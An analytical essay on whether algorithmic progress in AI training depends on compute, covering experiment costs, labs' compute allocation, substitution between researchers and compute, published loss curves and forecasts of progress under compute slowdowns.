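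*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pre-training loss since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If compute had grown steadily along a single scaling line, the fall would have slowed, because each year would have removed the same proportion of a shrinking reducible loss. OpenAI must therefore have increased compute faster, improved its data or found better methods, but a plot of loss against date cannot show which.

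Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, considers algorithmic progress the main source of recent growth in capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also includes Anthropic's loss curve. These accounts make it more likely that developers are still finding substantial improvements, but they do not show that any new method has a steeper line than the Transformer. To show that, a developer would have to train models with the new and old methods at several scales and publish both lines.

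## How much compute does it take to find and test a better algorithm?

Researchers have developed important training methods with very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4×10^19 FLOP. Eight Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed could repeat them in an hour and a half. Yet AI companies use most of their research and development compute for work other than final training runs, including about 90% at OpenAI in 2024. Many ideas fail, and testing the good ones at larger scales can take far more compute than the first experiment.

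### Why a small test can mislead

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually tries it in a small model first. The idea may look good only because the model is small. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, strict filtering of web text helped small models but held back larger ones that trained for long enough. An idea can also look worse in a small model than it would in a larger one. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, multi-query and sparse attention made the smaller model worse but had almost no effect on the performance of one twice its size.

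A developer will notice the first kind of mistake in a larger run, though that run uses more compute. It may never notice the second, because it has little reason to keep testing an idea that has already failed.

One remedy is to train models of several sizes with the old and new methods and compare the slopes. If each run uses ten times as much compute as the one before, the largest takes 90% of the total, so the cost of testing an idea depends almost entirely on how large the largest test has to be. Suppose a developer has an experiment budget equal to nine frontier training runs. If the largest test needs a tenth of a frontier run's compute, the budget covers about 80 ideas. If a thousandth is enough, it covers about 8,000. (This ignores the cost of tuning each method and of training the baseline.)

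The size of experiment needed varies between ideas. By Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines, a Transformer trained with only 10^16 FLOP is already about 15 times as efficient as an LSTM, so even a tiny experiment would reveal the advantage. Mixture of experts is harder to judge because its gain rises by only about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, and Clark and colleagues' choice of training data was enough to make the gain appear to fall with compute instead.

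Tom Davidson suggests that growing hardware has also made discovery easier. Each time researchers get larger computers, they can look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody has searched and easy discoveries remain. Davidson compares two estimates for image classifiers. In one, the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months. In the other, which also covers newer, more accurate models, the halving time was nine months. This is weak evidence because estimates at a fixed accuracy vary widely with the accuracy chosen.

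### What published methods cost to develop

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 pre-training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from three earlier models. For each method, Barnett added up the compute for all the models in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). An H100 GPU runs at about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

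| Method | What it does | Total FLOP | Hardware, TFLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into common sequences of letters | 9.0×10^18 | 23 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.8×10^19 | 329 |
| Transformer | Connects each token directly to earlier ones | 4.0×10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Rescales the numbers inside the network | 1.4×10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data around the chip's memory | 6.2×10^20 | 2,540 |
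| ZeRO | Divides the memory needed for training among chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

ZeRO is one of nine methods whose experiments used negligible FLOP. Researchers don't need a full training run to check a method that produces the same mathematical result more efficiently, but they may need many chips at once.

Among the other methods, the compute used in the original experiments grew 2.53× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86× to 3.38×. Hardware speed grew 2.14× a year. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more money.

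This growth doesn't prove that new ideas require more compute than old ones. Barnett found that researchers with faster hardware ran larger experiments, and some may have done so only because the hardware allowed it. The experiments also grew more slowly than the training runs of notable models. If the compute used in those runs grew 4.1× a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the typical published experiment halved in size relative to them about every 17 months.

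Barnett then asked which methods researchers could still have developed if each project's compute had been capped. A cap equal to the FLOP used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of the methods, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on AI chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

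If the trends continue to 2028, the median method will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s to develop. Caps at those levels might then slow progress, even though developers used 10 to 100 times more to train the frontier models of 2025.

The estimate exaggerates the effect of a cap in one respect, because researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. But it omits failed experiments, later tests at larger scales, and everything that companies keep secret. It also gives every method equal weight, even though the Transformer led to a larger efficiency gain than most of the other methods combined. A cap at GPT-2's compute would have allowed the original Transformer experiments. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that important ideas can start in small experiments, but much weaker evidence that a company restricted to small experiments could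 progress as quickly.

A limit on all of a company's research compute would also cover failed experiments and larger tests. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to research on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven by AI systems doing AI research) by a year.

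### How AI companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors. The total combines $3 billion that OpenAI classed as training with an estimated $2 billion for research. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes the two.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which probably took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s between 90 and 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying these figures gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the high end is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

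Denain and Wu made similar estimates for two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu expected a company behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share doesn't. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without their training runs, the share falls to 12.2%, though this is probably too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

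These are shares of spending, and experiments usually perform fewer operations per dollar than final training runs because chips sit idle between trials, jobs fail, and researchers stop to look for errors. If OpenAI's other R&D work performed half as many operations per dollar as its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of FLOP instead of 9.6%. The remaining compute would still be several times larger, though not all of it went to testing algorithms.

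Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute went to safety research, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Counting only the R&D work done by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capabilities. The figures don't separate experiments from final training runs, so they can't be compared with the shares in the table.

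The spending pattern suggests that experiments are valuable to these companies, since each could have used some of those chips for a larger final run instead. It doesn't show how much progress they would lose with fewer experiments. That depends partly on whether researchers could make up for the lost compute by choosing and designing experiments more carefully.

### Can researchers substitute for compute?

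The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants a given amount of research done as cheaply as possible will use σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a shortage of one doesn't have to hold back research for long. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce becomes a bottleneck. If σ is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions.

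The usual formula for the combined research input F is

F = [γ·E^ρ + (1 − γ)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where E is experiment compute, H is the number of researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. When ρ is negative, adding researchers eventually stops helping. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with ρ = −0.2, which corresponds to σ = 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up progress only about 30-fold. With equal weights and fixed compute, the limit is 2^5, or 32 times. A modest departure from σ = 1 is enough to impose a ceiling.

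Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices. They used 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. In their first version, the research inputs are researchers and FLOP, and σ is 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. In the second, the inputs are researchers and experiments close to the size of a frontier training run, and σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make compute and researchers almost perfect complements.

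The same data can give opposite answers. For example, at a hypothetical company, the price of compute halves over the period, but frontier training runs become four times as large.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | 100 | 150 |
| Cost of a researcher | 1 | 1 |
| Experiment compute | 100 | 400 |
| Cost of a unit of compute | 1 | 0.5 |
| Compute in a frontier run | 10 | 40 |
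| Frontier-sized experiments | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of a frontier-sized experiment | 10 | 20 |

Measured in FLOP, compute became half as expensive and the company bought 2.7 times as much per researcher, so σ is about 1.4. We can instead count frontier-sized experiments, each of which became twice as expensive. The number per researcher fell by only a third, apparently because the company found experiments hard to do without, so σ is about 0.6 by this measure.

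The choice between the versions therefore depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, FLOP is the better measure. If they have to test ideas near the frontier, research needs more compute each time frontier runs grow. Whitfill and Wu allow for experiments at a fixed fraction of frontier size, since a constant fraction doesn't affect the estimate of σ. But the fraction may have changed as researchers got better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

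A bigger problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it were constant, but the second version needs data on how the number of frontier-sized experiments changed, and this assumption makes that number the same every year. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the estimate of σ depends on how headcount varied with prices. The near-zero result is therefore weak evidence about experiments.

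The first estimate is also uncertain, because it depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the value of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. The second estimate stayed near zero in most of their checks.

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, where AI systems now do much of the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the company's progress for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3× to 3×, and saw no clear bottleneck. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR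 found most informative.

METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%, reasoning that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase its R&D compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which implies an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) of 1. Doubling labour alone would raise the rate of progress by a factor of 1.46, while doubling both would double it. Fast progress at a company whose compute is growing rapidly therefore doesn't show how fast it would progress if its compute stayed fixed.

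Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from such historical data. The records of research effort are poor. For example, a count of papers on language models misses the residual connection, a shortcut between layers that the Transformer uses but that came from computer vision. Academic research is left out if one counts only the staff and compute of AI companies.

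Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. If the groups with little compute did nearly as well, that would suggest experiment compute is less of a bottleneck. A second experiment would test how well methods developed in small training runs work in large ones. They acknowledge that testing this at frontier scale requires a training run that only a few companies can afford.

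### A formula for algorithmic progress

Forecasters often combine these ideas in a simple equation:

Ȧ/A = E^λ·A^(−β)

A is training efficiency relative to a starting year, and Ȧ/A is its proportional growth rate. E is experiment compute, in units chosen so that the equation needs no constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the same equation with research labour in place of E, following a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones.

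The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up as experiment compute E increases. Doubling E multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. λ is below 1 if experiments run at the same time partly duplicate one another, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls stepping on toes. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency A rises. Doubling A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

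Taking logarithms gives

log(Ȧ/A) = λ·log E − β·log A

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side is constant. The right side must be constant too, so the two terms have to grow equally fast. Writing g_E and g_A for the growth rates of E and A,

λ·g_E = β·g_A, and therefore g_A = (λ/β)·g_E

These are continuous growth rates, the natural logarithms of the yearly multipliers. Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 0.6, and experiment compute quadruples every year. The extra compute alone would double the pace of research each year. Efficiency growth settles at about 3.2× a year, because a gain of that size makes further improvements twice as hard to find, which cancels the effect of the extra compute.

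For OpenAI, Ho and Whitfill use growth rates of about 1.3 for compute and 1.1 for efficiency, equivalent to 3.7× and 3× a year. If compute is the only research input, λ/β is 1.1/1.3, or about 0.85. The compute figure is for the company's total spending, which may not grow at the same rate as its experiments. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates a similar growth rate for OpenAI's total computing power, about 4× a year. It expects growth at the leading companies to slow once they use most of the world's AI chips, unless chip production speeds up.

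The ratio λ/β determines the steady rate of progress, but the individual exponents determine how quickly progress responds to a change in compute. If experiment compute stopped growing, a growth rate of 1.1 would halve in less than a year with β = 1 but take about nine years with β = 0.1.

The equation has no separate term for researchers. Ho and Whitfill add one, giving labour a weight of one third and compute two thirds, based on how OpenAI divides its research spending. OpenAI's staff grew at a rate of about 0.85, so the combined input grew at about 1.15, which raises λ/β to 0.96. Doubling labour alone would achieve a third as much as doubling both inputs.

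The equation also leaves out the time that experiments take. It allows a decade of progress in an afternoon if there is enough compute, even when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that progress may be limited by how well millions of AI researchers can divide their work and combine the results.

Better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If researchers only need to reach a fixed level of capability in their tests, each FLOP of experiment compute becomes A times as useful. Replacing E with A·E changes the steady rate to λ/(β − λ) times the growth of E, provided β is larger than λ. With the exponents from the example above, the multiplier rises from 0.83 to 5. This doesn't apply to frontier-sized experiments, because developers use better algorithms to make frontier models more capable rather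 than to shrink the runs.

If only frontier-sized experiments are informative, the input should be E/K, where K is the compute of a frontier run. The steady rate is then (λ/β)·(g_E − g_K). If E and K grow equally fast, as Whitfill and Wu assumed, the number of such experiments stays constant and, under this equation, progress gradually slows toward zero. Efficiency has improved for more than a decade, so either researchers have learned more from smaller experiments, the number of large ones has grown, or improvements have not become much harder to find.

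The equation also treats A as the same at every training scale. If some of the historical gain appeared only because final runs grew, the calculation wrongly counts that part as a result of experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for small training runs, including their rough allowance for better data, works out to about 1.5× a year. Using that instead of 3× reduces λ/β from 0.85 to 0.31.

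A company that expands its research without enlarging its final runs can run more frontier-sized experiments, but it misses the gains that appear only in larger runs. OpenAI did something similar in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the company's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, while its flagship model's final run became smaller.

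## Does algorithmic progress continue when training runs stop growing?

AI models have become much more capable without steadily larger training runs. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025, although Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train. In 2026, Anthropic advanced the frontier with models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP. But OpenAI was spending more on research compute at the same time, and Anthropic very probably was too. These examples therefore don't show how fast algorithms would improve if all compute stopped growing.

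### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took far less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, noted that the FLOP figure covers both pre-training and post-training, including reinforcement learning.

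For comparison, Epoch AI's estimates of the chips and time needed to train GPT-4.5 imply about 1.2×10^26 to 5.7×10^26 FLOP, if the chips ran at 40% of full speed. Anthropic therefore advanced the frontier in 2026 with less training compute than OpenAI probably used for a single model in early 2025, so not every advance needs a larger final run than the one before.

McCandlish's statement gives a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, not a growth rate, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's runs stopped growing. It would still be true if the company's typical run had grown from 10^25 to 9×10^25 FLOP. The word "most" also allows for exceptions. In the same LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other developers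 may need more compute for the same result.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of a December post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, reports that he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, provided that research keeps getting more productive. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

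### Two loss curves without a compute axis

Kaplan's post was a reply to Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the pre-training loss of 13 OpenAI models two weeks earlier. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase that the models had not seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

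Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception. The models still became far more capable. The table compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
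| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so only changes within a company are meaningful. The capability scores are not strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

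From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same loss. These gains came mostly from what the companies did after pre-training, especially reinforcement learning. Kaplan therefore objects to using loss alone as a limit on AI development.

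Pre-training also improved quickly in 2026. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 by November in an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year. Some of that acceleration comes from mixing release dates with the earlier dates of internal models, but the internal models alone improved just as fast, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November.

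OpenAI's acceleration looks larger but is harder to interpret. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary. This makes each token cover more text on average and harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model has improved. The switch could have hidden some progress in the slow period. OpenAI also used only a small amount of held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this. The capability index did not speed up by close to the factor of seven, so a given fall in loss does not always bring the same gain in capability.

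How much compute the improvement was worth depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which nobody outside the company can estimate well. Suppose reducible loss falls with compute at Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154. The drop from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would then be worth 3 times the compute if the irreducible loss is 0, 17 times if it is 0.5, and 62 times if it is 0.6.

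Even an exact figure would give only the total growth in effective compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the drop came from larger runs.

### What else was growing

Final runs are only one use of compute, and both companies had other ways to improve their models, of which reinforcement learning is the best documented. Epoch AI found that the top score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models.

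At first, developers could expand reinforcement learning without making the whole run much larger. Suppose pre-training takes 10^26 FLOP and reinforcement learning takes 10^24. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase brings the total to 2×10^26 FLOP, and one more brings it to 1.1×10^27. A developer can therefore make fast progress at nearly constant training compute until reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the run.

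*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, uses this argument to predict that growth in METR's time horizon will slow in 2026 or 2027. The time horizon is the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. It grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. Growth showed no sign of slowing by November 2026, when METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

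Research compute is harder to observe from outside. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, METR ruled out larger training runs as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration but did not rule out more research compute. If so, METR's assessment is direct evidence that progress can speed up without faster growth in final training runs, but it provides little evidence about progress on a fixed research budget. In an interview with METR, one researcher at the company described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

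If AI makes researchers K times as productive, and the company responds by using K times as much research compute, Tadepalli's formula gives a joint effect of K^0.55 × K^0.45, with 55% due to labour and 45% to compute. Dividing the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI in the same proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute. The calculation assumes that compute does not get more expensive as the company uses more. If the price rose steeply, Anthropic would have bought less, and AI's share would be larger.

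Distillation is a third possibility. The 10^26 FLOP for a model does not normally include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote or graded some of its training text. If Anthropic used its largest models to teach smaller ones, the smaller ones would still depend on a large run. Distillation cannot easily explain a model that outperforms all others, unless its teacher is unreleased. An unreleased teacher is possible, since Anthropic had three unreleased models in the second half of 2026.

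### If progress follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a general slowdown in compute would do to METR's time horizon. They treat the time horizon Y as a function of effective compute, A·C, where A is training efficiency and C is training compute. For efficiency, they use the equation from the previous section, in which experiment compute E drives progress and improvements get harder to find. Once efficiency growth has settled at its steady rate,

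g_Y = γ·(g_C + (λ/β)·g_E)

where each g is a continuous growth rate and γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate g, this becomes

g_Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·g

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and the compute of developers such as OpenAI both grew at roughly constant rates. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was also constant, so growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute and would halve if compute growth halved.

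This result depends on several assumptions. The first is that research labour has no effect on algorithms, so AI researchers cannot speed up progress on their own. The others are that training and experiment compute stay in a fixed proportion, and that an efficiency gain multiplies training compute by the same factor at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues consider the first assumption debatable and add researchers in an extension. The result stays the same if the number of researchers grows at about the same rate as compute, but progress slows less if that number keeps growing while compute growth slows.

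The researchers tested one part of the theory on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same algorithms, so a plot of log time horizon against log compute should give straight lines with the same slope. For most of these models, the researchers estimated the time horizon from scores on other tests. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families over about four orders of magnitude of compute, and 95% after an adjustment for models whose size and training data were out of balance. The lines levelled off slightly at the highest levels of compute.

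Whitfill and colleagues don't regard this as decisive, since it comes from only two model families. It is also a weak test of whether efficiency gains depend on scale. Both families are Transformers from 2024, so the test could not have detected a change in slope like the one between the LSTM and the Transformer.

One forecast of the effects of a slowdown uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, as reported in the press in 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

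| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
| --- | --- |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

The delay is longer for 80% success because models reach any given task length later at that standard, so more of the remaining growth happens after the slowdown. If the growth rate halves, each doubling takes fourteen months instead of seven. A milestone three doublings away is then delayed by 21 months, and one ten doublings away by almost six years.

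The first equation can also be used to estimate what happens if only the final runs stop growing, which is closer to this section's question. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, which is 3.3× a year if the horizon doubles every seven months. Their estimate for efficiency growth is about 3.5× a year. These rates imply that γ is about 0.49, so ten times the effective compute would give a time horizon three times as long. If C stays fixed and experiments keep growing at the old rate, the time horizon would double about every 14 months, half as fast as before.

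This assumes the whole 3.5× continues at a fixed run size. If the rate at fixed scale is closer to 1.5× a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' small runs suggest, the time horizon would double only every three and a half years. That is probably too pessimistic, because the 1.5× leaves out reinforcement learning. In either case, if experiment compute also stopped growing, progress would gradually slow toward zero.

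Evidence since the theory was published has not supported it well. If the time horizon were strictly proportional to compute, compute would have to grow tenfold a year for the horizon to do the same, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows only about 4× a year. The expansion of reinforcement learning could explain the difference, as could AI systems doing more of the research, which the model excludes by assumption. Compute may still be important, but forecasters can no longer apply a ratio measured between 2019 and 2025 to a future slowdown.

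### When better algorithms need larger runs

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares two simple formulas for capability that express the disagreement. Let A be the level of the algorithms and T the training compute, both relative to a starting year. On the usual view, capability is A·T. On the alternative, it is min(A, T)·T, so for a given T, better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T.

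| | A | T | A·T | min(A, T)·T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both grow 100× | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Then only algorithms improve 10× | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Then the run also grows 10× | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two formulas give the same result as long as A and T rise together. They differ only in the third row, where the algorithms improve but the run stays the same size. The better algorithms multiply capability by ten under A·T and have no effect under min(A, T)·T. When the run grows in the last row, capability under the second formula rises a hundredfold with a tenfold increase in compute, and the two formulas match again.

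The second formula is too extreme as a description of past progress. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines imply that a Transformer was already about 15 times as efficient as an LSTM in a run of 10^16 FLOP, so it brought benefits even without larger runs. The lines describe an algorithm that helps at small scale and helps more at large scale, which falls between the two formulas.

The paper's main reply is that researchers chose methods to suit growing training runs and could have looked for others if T had stopped growing. The historical record could therefore understate how much algorithmic progress is possible at constant T.

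The evidence doesn't settle whether algorithmic progress would continue if training runs stopped growing. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which combined yearly model recipes and datasets in the experiment described earlier, found gains of 12× from better data and 3.7× from better model recipes between 2019 and 2025 at a fixed 10^19 FLOP. Progress at small scale therefore continued even while the largest companies were aiming at much larger runs, and more effort might have produced more of it. But small runs are cheap, so academics and hobbyists have been able to search for improvements there for years, and the easy ones may already have been found.

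The more recent evidence is from Anthropic, whose capability scores have risen faster than before. If its runs have really stayed below 10^26 FLOP for some time, its researchers have had a reason to get more out of runs of that size. We would expect the faster rise if the reply is right, but we would also expect it from more reinforcement learning and a larger research budget, so it supports the reply only weakly.

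### Progress at a fixed 10^18 FLOP

Forethought reads the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper as implying that holding compute at 10^18 FLOP would have cut the efficiency gain up to 2025 to 155×. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7.

Most of the 155-fold gain comes from one discovery, the Transformer. By the lines fitted in the revised paper, replacing the LSTM with the Transformer gives a gain of 26× to 91× at 10^18 FLOP, depending on which design's compute is held at that level. The remaining gain is very roughly 2× to 6× over eight years. For efficiency to keep doubling every 13 months at constant compute, there would therefore have to be another discovery on the scale of the Transformer, or faster progress from data and post-training, which the estimate mostly leaves out. The overall gain would be smaller at 10^16 FLOP and much larger at 10^22.

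These figures suggest slower progress at constant compute, but Forethought also sees a case for faster progress. The scale-independent view holds that researchers draw on a single set of possible improvements, which stays the same as runs get larger. If progress is instead scale-dependent, larger runs keep making new improvements possible, so what researchers found at 10^18 FLOP is weak evidence of what they could find at 10^27, and even weaker evidence for 10^32.

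The argument for slower progress has better evidence because it extrapolates from measured trends. Forethought has only analogies to suggest that the new pools of improvements are rich. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, but people can do many things that no other primate can. There is probably more to gain from organising 10,000 people well than from organising ten. These examples make it plausible that larger systems have more room for improvement, but they don't show how much more, or how quickly researchers would find it.

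The size of the correction also depends on how a developer measures its progress. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that companies probably compare each new model with the previous year's algorithms, not a 2012 design. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company records a gain of about 3.3×. To remove the effect of the larger run, it should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

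The correction is modest because runs grow only threefold between the two measurements. By the fitted lines, even the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by only about 1.5× when the Transformer's compute triples. Davidson's argument therefore seems right for a company that updates its reference every year. It does not extend to estimates such as Ho and colleagues', which cover a decade in which training compute grew about a million-fold. The argument also depends on Davidson's guess about how companies calculate their gains, and he asks them to publish results for scaled-down versions of new models so that others can check.

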